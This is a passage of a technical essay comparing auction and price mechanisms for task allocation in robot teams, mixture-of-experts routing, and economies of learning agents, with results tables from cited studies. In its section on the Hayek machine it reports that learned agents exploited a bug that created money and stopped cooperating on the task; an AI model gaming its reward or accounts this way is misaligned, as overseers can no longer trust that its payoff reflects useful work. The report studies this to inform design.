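Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues (2005), in *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, proved that the one-at-a-time auction never produces more than twice the minimum total travel. In each round, the nearest unassigned target is some distance *d* from a robot's starting point or from a target already assigned. A robot can add that target with a detour there and back, so the lowest bid is at most 2*d*. Over all rounds, these distances add up to no more than the length of the shortest network linking every target to a robot. The best routes also form such a network, so the auction's total is at most twice theirs.

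The proof assumes that the robots know the terrain, that a given journey is equally long for every robot and in either direction, and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It still holds if robots estimate their bids by inserting each new target at the best point in their current route, which is fast to compute. If a robot discovers a wall across its path, the team auctions the unvisited targets again, and the guarantee applies only to what the robots know at that point. Koenig and colleagues also note that for other goals, such as finishing early, they cannot guarantee a result within a fixed multiple of the best possible one.

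The worst case for total travel lies between 1.5 and 2 times the minimum. For example, suppose robot 1, a target, robot 2 and another target are in a row, each 1 metre from the next. Both robots bid 1 for the first target. If robot 2 wins the tie, it must travel back past its starting point to reach the second target, and the total is 3 metres instead of 2.

The consensus-based bundle algorithm lets each robot claim several tasks before it hears from the others. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) designed it for fleets of autonomous vehicles that communicate only with their neighbours, in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Each robot builds an ordered list of tasks, repeatedly adding the one that raises its score most, provided its bid beats the highest it knows of. Neighbours then compare their records of the highest bids. A robot that has been outbid on a task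 drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because their scores depended on the lost task.

The algorithm guarantees at least 50% of the best possible total score under two main conditions. The robots must agree on the facts that determine the scores, and taking on one task must never make another task more valuable to the same robot. If the robots disagree about the facts, they can still reach a plan without conflicts, but the 50% guarantee no longer holds.

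The second condition rules out complementarity. It fails in the corridor, where robot 1 needs less extra fuel to reach B if it is already going to A. The condition can hold if the score depends on how soon a robot arrives, because extra stops cause delay. An operator therefore cannot assume that the 50% guarantee applies to a team trying to save fuel.

Both auctions are greedy procedures that a central planner with a map could run by itself, but in an auction the robots can compute their bids in parallel.

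### When messages go missing

The case for decentralised bidding seems strongest when robots can't rely on their radio links. Lott and Honary (2026) tested this in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, mainly with four simulated robots and ten targets on a 19-by-19 grid. None of the methods used a central planner, but in one of them each robot planned for the whole team by solving the same matching problem from shared data, then carried out its own part of the plan.

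In one experiment, the robots had to settle on a plan before moving:

| Method | Longest route, in steps | Total travel, in steps | Computing time | Stable plans, all messages delivered | Stable plans, half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle auction | 40 | 61.5 | 87 ms | 98 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Matching | 22.5 | 70 | 5 ms | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Predicting teammates' plans | 40 | 51.5 | 53 ms | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
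| Genetic search | 21 | 50 | 1,346 ms | 100 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

The routes and times are medians from runs in which all messages were delivered. The genetic search, which produces improved plans from a population of earlier ones, had separate settings for the two travel goals.

The matching method kept its perfect record under message loss because every robot already knew all the targets and starting positions, so the robots didn't need to exchange messages. If each robot had private information, such as knowing that its wheel was damaged or its battery was low, the robots would have had to share it, and losing those messages could have led them to compute different plans. The experiment shows that bidding is a fragile way to coordinate robots that already know the same things, but it does not test bidding when the bids would carry new information.

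The differences were smaller when robots could revise their plans while moving. Averaged over 24 kinds of poor connection, the longest route was 26.9 steps with the bundle auction and 24.8 with matching. In larger missions, the auction also needed less computing time than matching. With 50 targets and good communication, the robots spent a total of 0.26 seconds computing over the whole mission with the auction and 0.96 seconds with matching. In the planning-only experiment with 50 targets, matching took 0.15 seconds but the auction took 310, because the robots had to agree on every target before setting off.

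Poor communication also changes how an auction should be designed. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026), raising the limit on a robot's list from one target to twelve reduced the bundle auction's total travel by 19% when all messages arrived. It also made the longest route 46% longer, because a few robots took on most of the work. When a quarter of messages were lost, total travel was lowest with a limit of two and 14% higher with a limit of twelve. Long lists let robots combine nearby targets, but they leave more outdated claims when messages go missing. A third method, in which robots predict one another's plans, still did best with long lists.

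### Central planners and a learned policy

Robots can also learn a rule for choosing tasks, with no bidding at all. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty*, simulated boats that gather information, carry goods and do maintenance, some of which needs several boats at once. New tasks appear during the mission, and storms slow the boats and interrupt their communications. When half the tasks were information gathering, the average times to finish everything and return were as follows:

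| Method | 12 boats, 50 tasks | 100 boats, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, run on each boat | 75.9 | 87.3 |
| Each boat takes its own cheapest task | 85.8 | 93.6 |
| Bundle auction | 90.5 | 105.3 |
| Central planner, cheapest assignments first | 101.8 | 91.4 |
| Central planner, matching | 109.0 | 99.5 |

The auction beat both central planners with 12 boats but lost to both with 100. A boat that couldn't reach the planner did nothing, and each idle boat was a bigger loss to the smaller team. Having each boat take the task that required the least effort from it beat the auction at both team sizes, probably because the auction needs several rounds of messages to reach agreement and the storms interrupted them.

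The planners used for comparison were rather weak. Neither computed the best possible plan, which can take hundreds of seconds for large problems. Their boats also had no standing instruction to follow when the link failed, although an operator could easily supply one. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the danger of having to wait for orders than about central planning.

The learned policy was the fastest at both sizes, though with 100 boats its lead over the better planner was small compared with the variation between missions. Each boat ran the policy separately, but the policy was trained centrally over 5,000 simulated missions, with rewards based on the whole team's result. As in team theory, the boats followed rules designed in advance, and they needed neither prices nor a planner during the mission.

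### Who writes the bids

In each of these simulated markets, a designer who already knew the objective wrote the bidding formula. Ygge and Akkermans used the building's performance measure to work out what each office should demand. The robots in the corridor bid their added travel because the team's objective is to minimise total travel.

Bidding the added travel can be wrong if the team has a different goal, such as finishing as soon as possible. Suppose the corridor has a fifth target at 14 metres. Robot 1 can reach it by walking 3 metres further, while robot 2, which also has to visit D, would need to walk 9 more. If the robots bid their added travel, robot 1 wins the target and walks 14 metres in total, while robot 2 walks 3. For the team to finish as soon as possible, each robot should instead bid the length of its whole route. Robot 2 then wins with a bid of 12 against 14, and the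 team finishes sooner, although total travel rises from 17 to 23 metres.

Simulations like these cannot show whether agents would find the right bids without such a designer. They also tend to give agents accurate knowledge of their own costs. The boats are an exception because storms made their estimates of travel and working time wrong. Lin and colleagues think this hurt the performance of every method that relied on those estimates, including the auction. An agent that repairs software knows even less about its costs, because it cannot measure its distance from a working program the way a robot measures its distance from a target.

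## Measurements from model training: pricing experts in a mixture-of-experts network

The bids in a mixture-of-experts network are scores learned in training. For each token, the router estimates how well every expert fits and sends the token to the *K* experts with the highest scores. The layer adds up those experts' outputs, weighting each by its score. Training adjusts the scores together with the rest of the network to reduce a single loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next token.

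A router that assigns tokens by score alone tends to overload some experts. The experts are on different processors, and the next layer cannot start until every token has passed through this one, so the other processors sit idle until the busiest one finishes. The imbalance also grows, because an expert that receives more tokens gets more training, its output improves, and the router scores it higher still, while the output of experts that receive few tokens stays poor.

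Engineers therefore want even loads. A common measure of imbalance is how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. This excess is 0 when the loads are perfectly balanced and 1 when the busiest expert has twice the average load.

### A penalty inside the training loss

The older remedy adds a balancing loss to the training loss:

α Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ.

Here fᵢ is expert *i*'s load relative to an even share, Pᵢ is the router's average score for that expert, and α sets the penalty's strength. Because fᵢ comes from counting tokens, a tiny change to the network usually doesn't affect it, so training can reduce the penalty only through Pᵢ. Training pushes down each expert's scores in proportion to its load, so fᵢ is in effect a charge for using expert *i*.

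This penalty changes the router's scores, which should reflect which experts help to predict the next token. The layer also uses those scores to weight the experts' outputs. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested penalty strengths from 0 to 0.01 in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. Weak penalties let the router concentrate on a few experts, and strong ones noticeably harmed the model's predictions.

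### A charge kept apart from the score

Wang and colleagues devised the adjustable number, called a bias, that DeepSeek adds to each expert's score. The bias affects only where a token goes, because the layer still weights the expert's output by the original score. After each batch, an expert's bias falls by a small fixed step, *u*, if its load was above average, and rises by *u* if its load was below average. Lowering an expert's bias amounts to raising the charge for using it.

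Suppose that four tokens need one expert each, and that experts A and B have room for two tokens each:

| Token | Score for A | Score for B | Score for A after a charge of 0.2 | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | A |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | A |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | B |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | B |

Without a charge, A gets the first three tokens. The scores total 2.8, but A is over capacity. Charging 0.2 for A moves the third token to B and lowers the total to 2.7. The third token is the right one to move because moving it lowers the total by only 0.1, whereas moving the second would lower it by 0.3 and moving the first by 0.7.

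As in Bertsekas's auction, the prices can be used to prove that the result is the best possible. The tokens' best scores after the charge total 2.3, and the charge on A's two places adds 0.4. No balanced assignment can score more than the sum, 2.7.

Any charge between 0.1 and 0.3 would produce this assignment. The bias rule reaches that range gradually. With the usual step of 0.001, it lowers A's bias and raises B's by 0.001 after every batch, so if the same four tokens kept coming back, the third would move to B after about fifty batches. Larger steps would be faster but less steady, as Weitzman warned of any search for a price. Wang and colleagues found that a step of 0.0001 balanced the loads too slowly early in training, and that a step of 0.01 made them fluctuate later.

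Using the rule instead of a balancing loss of strength 0.001 made the experts' loads far more even. The busiest expert's excess load fell from 0.72 to 0.04 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 0.52 to 0.04 in one with 3 billion. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by less than 1%, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger.

### The assignment problem behind the rule

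Wang and colleagues arrived at the rule by intuition and experiment. The theory that Han and Zhong published in December 2025 derives it from an assignment problem much like the one that Bertsekas's auction solves. Let there be *T* tokens and *E* experts, let γᵢₖ be token *i*'s score for expert *k*, and let xᵢₖ be 1 if the token goes to that expert and 0 if not. A perfectly even load is L = KT/E. The problem is to

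maximise Σᵢₖ γᵢₖxᵢₖ, with Σₖ xᵢₖ = K for each token and Σᵢ xᵢₖ = L for each expert.

Each expert's constraint has a dual variable, pₖ, which plays the part of the bias. A primal-dual method updates the assignment and the dual variables in turn. Given the current biases, each token goes to the *K* experts with the highest γᵢₖ + pₖ. The biases then respond to the resulting loads, Aₖ:

pₖ ← pₖ + ε(L − Aₖ).

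The DeepSeek rule is the version in which ε shrinks as the load error grows, so that every step has size *u*. The procedure takes one step per batch and never solves the problem for any single batch.

One price per expert is enough because the total score is the sum of the individual scores. The theory therefore assumes that two experts are never worth more together than separately, which rules out the difficulty with pricing two machines one at a time. This assumption may not hold for real experts.

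Han and Zhong prove that if the scores stay fixed and the steps are small enough, every expert's load eventually comes within E − 1 tokens of *L* and stays there. In their experiments, with 64 experts, six experts per token and about 262,000 tokens per batch, that would be within 0.3% of an even load. But each step must be small enough that it never moves two tokens between the same pair of experts at once. With that many tokens and all scores between 0 and 1, the step would have to be below four millionths. Engineers use 0.001, and the scores change constantly as the network learns. The proof therefore explains why the rule pushes loads in the right direction, but it is a weaker guide to how even they will be.

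A second analysis lets the scores vary at random from batch to batch. If the steps shrink over time, the expected total shortfall against the best fixed set of biases grows only with the logarithm of the number of batches. Han and Zhong tested shrinking steps on models with 1 billion parameters, choosing the settings for each rule that gave the lowest loss on held-out text:

| Rule | Loss on held-out text | Average imbalance |
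|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 3.690 | 0.074 |
| Bias, fixed steps | 3.654 | 0.089 |
| Bias, ε shrinking as 1/*n* after *n* batches | 3.682 | 0.089 |
| Bias, ε shrinking as 1/√*n* | 3.646 | 0.090 |

The balancing loss gave the most even loads here, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. The two groups measured imbalance differently, and Han and Zhong's search selected a penalty a thousand times as strong, which probably explains much of the reversal. Both found that models trained with the bias rule predicted text better.

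### Why the router doesn't solve the problem exactly

In 2021, Mike Lewis and colleagues had already treated routing as an assignment problem. Their BASE layers ran a shortened version of Bertsekas's auction on every batch. Han and Zhong explain that this is unattractive in a large model because the network has dozens of these layers in sequence, and each would have to finish all the rounds of its auction before the next could start. The bias rule avoids this wait by carrying its prices over from one batch to the next.

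In expert choice, another early design, each expert selects the tokens that score highest for it until it is full, so the loads are always equal. But whether an early token gets a place then depends on later tokens, which leaks information about them to a model that is learning to predict the next token. Wang and colleagues calculated that a network with nine such layers and 16 experts, with an average of two experts per token, could leak about 50 bits per token, while identifying one token in their vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. The bias rule avoids this leak by using the loads from earlier batches.

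Expert choice still suits diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. Ni reports that in these models it performed about as well as letting tokens choose their experts, with higher throughput and a perfectly balanced load.

These two designs show that a central planner would have to see all the other tokens to place the first one optimally. When a trained model is generating text, the later tokens do not exist yet. The stored biases represent the expected demand from those tokens.

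### Reading the price off a ranking

The bias rule responds only to whether an expert is over or under its share, so it needs a well-chosen step size. Su (2026), in *MoE World Tour*, derived a rule called quantile balancing that needs no step size. In the example with four tokens, A's score exceeds B's by 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. A has room for two tokens, so the charge must fall between 0.3 and 0.1, and the router can set it immediately from the ranking instead of adjusting it over fifty batches. With more experts, the ranking compares each expert's score with the score it has to beat. The score to beat depends on the other experts' charges, so an exact solution alternates between calculating the scores to beat and the charges. In practice, Su makes one pass per batch, starting from the previous charges.

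An earlier method allowed only charges, not subsidies. In Su's tests, this slowed balancing considerably, because the method could move tokens away from popular experts but could not direct enough to underused ones. Su also found that quantile balancing worked particularly well in a network's first layers, where the bias rule often fails. Quantile balancing usually had no significant advantage where the bias rule already worked.

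Ranking is harder when many processors each hold part of the batch, which may contain millions of tokens. Su approximated the charge by computing one for each part and averaging the results. This is inexact, just as a country's median income is not the average of its regional medians. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, found the exact cutoff by counting in two rounds. The processors first together count the tokens in each of 256 coarse ranges to identify the range that contains the cutoff. They then repeat the count for 256 finer divisions of that range. For 48 layers with 256 experts each, the counts take about 25 megabytes per training step, regardless of the number of tokens.

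So the most accurate price comes from pooling statistics on demand from all the tokens. Hayek thought this kind of pooling would lose the details that matter, but here it loses nothing the calculation needs, because the only relevant fact about a token is how much it would gain from each expert, and the router has already computed that number.

Neitemeier and colleagues tested the method on a model with 7.5 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 0.5 billion. After training on 100 billion tokens, the results were as follows. The excess is for the worst layer, and the last column measures prediction error on six benchmarks:

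| Method | Excess over the whole batch | Excess on a single processor's share | Error, in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged quantiles | 0.92 | 5.96 | 0.678 |
| Exact quantiles | 0.74 | 5.38 | 0.657 |
| Exact quantiles and a balancing loss | 0.71 | 4.71 | 0.685 |
| Exact quantiles and load-error injection | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.676 |

The third column shows a limit of having one price per expert. Suppose one processor handles the half of a batch that is program code, another handles the half that is poetry, and one expert specialises in code. That expert may receive its fair share of the whole batch but twice its share on the first processor and nothing on the second, and a single price cannot correct this imbalance.

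Load-error injection deals with these local imbalances by adding each expert's local overload directly to the training signal for its scores. This improved local balance but increased the error at 100 billion tokens. After 500 billion, the average test score was 48.6% with a rescaled version of the injection and 48.3% without it, and the local excess was 4.15 with it and 5.14 without it. Neitemeier and colleagues trained with only one random seed and did not estimate how much results vary between runs, so the small difference in scores could be chance. They also did not measure how much the more even loads sped up training.

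### Charges that the router learns from

*φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the charge back into the training loss, but calculates it from a running average, *m*, of the probability that the router gives each expert. A function φ measures how uneven these averages are, and each expert's price is the slope of φ with respect to that expert's average. Training then adds a penalty equal to the sum of each expert's price times its current probability. The running average lets a batch of mostly code go to the code experts, as long as the loads even out over time.

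If φ is half the sum of squares, an expert's price is its average probability. Chen and colleagues recommend negative entropy, Σ *m* log *m*, which gives a price of log *m* + 1. If one expert's average probability is twice another's, its price is then about 0.69 higher, however small the two probabilities are. In a comparison of eleven functions, negative entropy had the lowest loss, 3.084 against 3.098 for squares, and the lowest excess, 0.10 against 0.61. They computed this excess from average probabilities instead of token counts, so it is not comparable with the earlier figures. The penalty had the same overall weight for every function, but with 16 experts near balance, the logarithmic price responds 16 times as strongly as the price from squares to a change in average probability. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether negative entropy did better because of the shape of its price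 or because of its strength.

Chen and colleagues trained models that use between 111 million and 986 million parameters per token. On three standard tests, the largest model scored 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points higher with φ-balancing than with the older balancing loss. They also fine-tuned three existing models on seven benchmarks each, and φ-balancing beat the balancing loss in 19 of the 21 cases.

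### Do the charges improve the model?

The bias rule was meant to improve the model by keeping balance out of the training loss. Later comparisons disagree about whether it does. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, found a clear disadvantage at two model sizes:

| Comparison | Measure | Balancing loss | Bias rule | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Perplexity | 7.97 | 7.92 | Bias rule |
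| Han and Zhong, 1 billion | Loss on held-out text | 3.690 | 3.654 | Bias rule |
| Chen and colleagues, 986 million in use per token | Score on the MMLU knowledge test | 42.7% | 42.5% | Balancing loss |
| Teng and colleagues, 10.3 billion | Average score on seven tests | 66.3% | 64.3% | Balancing loss |

Wang and colleagues invented the bias rule, while Chen's and Teng's groups were each promoting a rival method, so none of the three groups had much reason to tune the competing method carefully. Su points out that the usual step of 0.001 suits scores between 0 and 1 and needs adjusting for other kinds of scores. This may explain part of the disagreement. The evidence that charges can even out loads is much stronger than the evidence that they improve predictions.

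Balanced loads do not guarantee useful experts. Teng and colleagues argue that when the router sends a token to a plausible but second-rate expert, the damage depends on how well that expert has been trained. Their method gives extra weight in training to experts whose tokens have high losses, and it raised the average score on the seven tests to 67.7%. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme failure in models of 60 and 180 billion parameters, with 768 experts per layer. The loads and losses looked normal throughout training, but the experts in the lower layers had become so weak that switching all of them off barely changed the model's quality.

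### What current open models use

Developers of open models have not settled on one rule. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese survey from August, describes the usual choice as either a balancing loss computed over a large batch or the bias rule. Han and Zhong report that DeepSeek used the bias rule for its V3 and V4 models. According to Neitemeier and colleagues, V3 also used a balancing loss applied to each sequence of text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes Arcee's own version of the bias rule, with smoothed and limited steps, which it developed for a model of 400 billion parameters.

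The largest of these models uses quantile balancing. Kimi (2026) announced in July that the rule had removed a sensitive setting from the training of Kimi K3, which sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active at a time. Neitemeier and colleagues note that K3's developers approximated the cutoff from pooled counts in fixed ranges. The charges remain in the finished model. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of running the model efficiently, describes a router that still adds a correction for each expert before choosing the top 16.

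K3's use of the rule shows that it works at the scale of a leading open model, but not how much it helped, because Kimi also changed the architecture, the training data and the optimiser.

### How far this is a market

The biases are prices in the linear programming sense, but the arrangement otherwise has little in common with a market. Nobody pays or collects the charges. Tokens have no budgets, so sending a token to the most heavily charged experts in one layer does not limit its options in the next. Experts have no stake in how many tokens they receive. No information is private, because the router itself computes every score that a token or an expert might otherwise have reported. The router is in effect a planner that uses shadow prices, as Hayek thought even a single mind with all the data would do.

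Prices help the planner because they save time and because the planner has to act before all the tokens have arrived. Training runs show that a few hundred numbers per layer, updated once per batch, can coordinate hundreds of thousands of assignments at a time. An orchestrator that assigns a steady stream of small, similar jobs could use the same method without asking its agents to bid.

The method is less promising for a small team with varied work. A training batch is so large that loads usually change little from one batch to the next, so the last batch's prices are still a good guide. Ten agents sharing a machine overnight run too few jobs for their loads to average out in this way, and a price based on yesterday's jobs may be badly wrong today. The right loads are also known in advance in a network with identical experts on identical processors, but in a team it may be best for one agent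 to work all night while another does nothing.

The scores are even harder to reproduce. Training works backwards from the loss to calculate how a small change in each selected expert's score would have altered it, and corrects the scores according to their effect on the shared objective. This calculation is not possible for agents that write and test software. If a note that one agent leaves on Monday helps another repair a fault on Wednesday, nobody can differentiate the repair with respect to the note, so the operator needs another way to work out what the note was worth.

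## Learning experiments: agents that buy and sell the right to act

One way to value the note is to let agents sell unfinished work. The agent that wants to take the next step buys the job from the agent that took the previous step. A helpful note makes the job worth more to the buyer, so the agent that left it gets a better price. In 1985 John Holland used this idea in a learning method called the bucket brigade.

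Suppose a job has two steps and earns 10 when it is finished. Agent A wins the first step with a bid of 4, which it pays to the house, the operator's own account. Agent B wins the second step with a bid of 7, which it pays to A. B then finishes the job and collects the reward:

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to the house | 7 from B | 3 |
| B | 7 to A | 10 as the reward | 3 |

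A profits without receiving the reward itself, because B expected to earn it and bid 7 for the right to act. If A had done its step badly, B would have had no reason to bid that much. In a longer chain, the reward takes several rounds to affect the earliest agents. The last agent profits first and can afford to bid more in the next round, which raises the income of the agent before it. That agent can then bid more in turn, and so on back to the first agent.

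### Who owns the job

Holland used the bucket brigade to train large sets of if-then rules. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, noted that these systems rarely kept a chain of more than a few rules stable. They blamed unclear ownership. Many rules were active at once and usually shared the reward, so a rule could profit by being active at the right moment, even if it did harm. In the two-step job, an agent C might interfere with B's work, cut the reward from 10 to 8 and still take half of it. B would receive 4 after paying 7, so it could not keep buying from A.

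Their remedy was a design that Baum (1999) had called the Hayek machine in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*. It auctions the whole world to one agent at a time. Only the owner may act, collect rewards and sell, and every payment goes to another agent. If agents accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns.

Each agent is a short computer program with some wealth. Before bidding, it simulates its own actions, estimates the value of the resulting state, and bids that amount or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits. An agent disappears if its wealth falls below its starting capital.

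Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a puzzle that required copying a stack of coloured blocks, with only three places to put blocks down. It earned a reward only if the copy was right and it declared itself finished. In the best run, the machine solved almost 90% of puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks, although hundreds of agents had to act in turn before any reward arrived. The other learning methods Baum and Durdanovic tried could handle stacks of at most eight blocks. Some of the machine's agents specialised in clearing away wrong blocks, many more in adding right ones, and a few in declaring the job finished.

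In that run, the researchers had given the machine a function that counted the correctly placed blocks. Without that function, it could solve stacks of about 50 blocks, still far larger than the other methods could.

The control runs are more useful for designing an internal market. When the system chose winners at random, with better odds for higher bids, it never solved more than six blocks. When new agents arrived with money from outside, or a bug let agents create money, they exploited that source of income and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. A tax that drained money too quickly also destroyed the economy. An operator that trains agents on their profits therefore has to get the accounts exactly right, because any error in them will affect what the agents learn.

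Payments can identify useful agents, but another process has to produce them. On Rubik's cube, the machine learned to solve about half the cube and then stopped improving, because the next improvement needed a longer piece of code than random mutation could find. None of these experiments included a planner. Baum and Durdanovic knew of a hand-written procedure that solves the block puzzle at any size, so the market was useful there only for learning a solution without being given one.

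### A theorem that needs clones

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof that agents bidding for their own profit in such a system would make the best decisions for the whole. For the proof, they changed the auction so that the winner pays the second-highest bid. The winner then changes the state of the job, collects any immediate reward and sells the result at the next auction.

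Let *Q*(*s*, *i*) be the total reward the team can expect if agent *i* acts in state *s* and the best agent acts at every later step. According to the theorem, a society in which every agent has at least one exact clone is in equilibrium when every agent bids its *Q*, and each winner then pays what it bid. Since the agent with the highest *Q* is the right one to act, the auctions produce the best possible sequence of decisions.

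The clones make the buyer's payment match the seller's reward. To reward A correctly for its work, the next auction should pay A the highest bid, but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If B bids 10 and its nearest rival bids 7, A receives 10 and B pays 7, so somebody has to supply the other 3. B could even bid 1,000 without paying more, which would make A's work look enormously valuable. If B has a clone and both bid what the job is worth to them, the top two bids are both 10, so B pays the full 10.

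Clones also make bad bids less likely to persist while agents are learning, but they don't rule them out. Chang and colleagues give an example in which acting is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the wrong agent wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid. With clones, one bid of 100 against three bids of 0 is also an equilibrium. The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents will learn to reach it.

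In a simulated corridor with a reward only at the far end, societies without clones failed to learn the best route. The society that learned fastest had clones and gave each seller exactly what the buyer paid. In a navigation task, Chang and colleagues also compared a cloned society with a central learner, a single policy that chose among the same pre-trained skills. The society adapted faster after they moved the reward to a different goal. From this one small task, they hypothesize that local payments disturb less of what the system has learned.

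With clones, the price A receives equals the value of the state it leaves behind, which many standard reinforcement learning methods already use. A central program can estimate each state's value and credit A with the improvement it made, without giving any agent an account. The theorem is therefore most useful for agents that pursue their own profit.

### Bids that never change

Random mutation limited the Hayek machine, and language models are a better source of new agents. Qi and colleagues built an economy in which a language model rewrites an agent's prompt based on how the agent succeeded or failed. Each agent has one prompt for deciding whether to wake up at a given step and another for acting. Of the agents that wake up, the highest bidder acts.

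When a newcomer first wakes up, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing one, so that the newcomer wins and gets a trial. The bid then stays fixed. Suppose acting in some situation is worth 10, counting both the reward and the resale price, and the current winner bids 6. It gains 4 each time it wins and becomes rich, so the system makes an altered copy, which enters with a bid of perhaps 6.5. Further copies enter at higher bids until one bids more than 10, loses money each time it wins and goes bankrupt. The surviving bids end up just below 10.

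Qi and colleagues prove that this happens if the situation keeps recurring, the payoffs are stable and good newcomers keep arriving. Their training runs on mathematics, finance and science used 30 to 100 tasks, so the bids probably had little time to settle. The fixed rule worked better than giving every agent the same bid, tying bids to wealth or letting the language model choose the bids.

Agents pay a regular rent, which eventually bankrupts those that never do anything useful. The system replaces a bankrupt agent by altering the prompt of the richest agent, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or by correcting the prompt of a failed one, which is exploration. If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the system removes it, restores the other agents' balances and tries the task again. During testing, payments and replacements stop, and the bids only set a fixed order of priority.

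The results look quite different depending on whether one reads the average or the best run:

| Task | Mean | Best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, one agent with every tool |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best, agents evolving without prices |
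| Cost of moving data between cloud regions | 673 | 657 | 930, an evolving coding agent |

In mathematics, the best run beat the single agent by 5 points, but the average run was 8 points worse. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an account from Qi's own institute, reports only the best run's 57%. An operator that trains one population should expect a result closer to the average. It could train several and keep the best, but it would need separate problems to identify which was best.

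The economy did improve a great deal from a weak start. The mathematics agents could write only 64 to 256 tokens per turn, and the untrained population solved 15.9% of the problems. The financial agents had only one tool each, but on average they beat the agent that had all four. Another test involved fitting neural network calculations to a chip, with designs scored on a combined measure of energy and delay, where lower is better. The economy's designs scored 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent with the same model.

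The scientific results are harder to interpret because the test had only 20 questions and the mean scores were taken across different stages of training rather than across finished populations. The best scores of 20% and 5% correspond to four correct answers and one.

### Selection or price?

Qi and colleagues removed parts of the economy one at a time in the financial research test:

| Version | Mean | Best |
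|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

This test also had 20 questions, worth 5 points each. Removing the auction lowered the mean by less than one question, while removing exploration lowered it by more than five questions. GEA, a rival method in which agents share experience and evolve without prices, scored 50.0%, half a question below the full economy's mean. GEA's agents had every tool, so the comparison isn't exact, but it doesn't suggest that prices made a large difference.

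Results on the data transfer task also favour selection as the explanation. The starting program cost about 1,035. A team of agents that made repeated attempts without evolving reached 999 at best, while the economy averaged 673.

Prices add little under this bidding rule. Among agents that activate in the same situations, the newest always has the highest bid because the system sets its bid above the others. The auction keeps choosing that agent until it runs out of money. An orchestrator could apply the same rule by keeping scores, trying each new agent until its results were bad enough to drop it.

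Much of the improvement seems to have come from the rewritten prompts. In the scientific tasks, the agent that does derivations gained instructions to count equations against unknowns and to substitute its answer back into the original equations. It then did many of the checks that a separate verifier used to do, and on some later questions the verifiers no longer activated. In the data transfer task, the agent that requests evaluations learned to run lightweight checks before requesting a resource-intensive one. A language model wrote these instructions, and the economy determined which ones were kept.

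The payments may still have helped with that selection, because wealth determines which agents the system copies. Measuring their contribution would require replacing the bucket brigade with a simpler rule, such as dividing each reward equally among the agents that took part, and none of the reported ablations did this. In the mathematics test, changing the size of the rewards or the rent lowered the mean by only 2 to 5 points, so the exact amounts don't seem to be critical.

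It is also unknown whether an economy of 10 to 17 agents, with repeated attempts during training, uses computation better than one stronger agent would. John says the team plans to compare, on equal budgets, a stronger model, more computation for a single model and a larger group of agents.

### When there is only one buyer

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, by Ian Gemp and colleagues, studies agents that learn to lower their bids to earn more, which Qi's agents cannot do. It begins with an objection to cloning agents. If two identical agents compete, the winner pays the full value of the job and earns nothing, so an outside provider has no reason to take part or to copy its own agent. This objection matters less inside one organisation, where the operator can copy any agent it owns and doesn't need the copies to make a profit.

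Having no rivals at all is worse. Suppose B is the only agent that can take the second step in the two-step job. B can then offer A almost nothing, so if A spent 1 on computing, it makes a loss and leaves the market. Any agent that used to sell to A loses its buyer and leaves too, and so on back to the start of the chain, even though the finished job is still worth 10.

A similar rival prevents this. If another agent could take the second step at an extra cost of 0.5, the job would be worth 9.5 to it, and B would have to bid about 9.5 to win. That bid covers A's costs and leaves B a profit of about 0.5. The rival needn't be a clone, but the closer its value is to B's, the less B can underbid.

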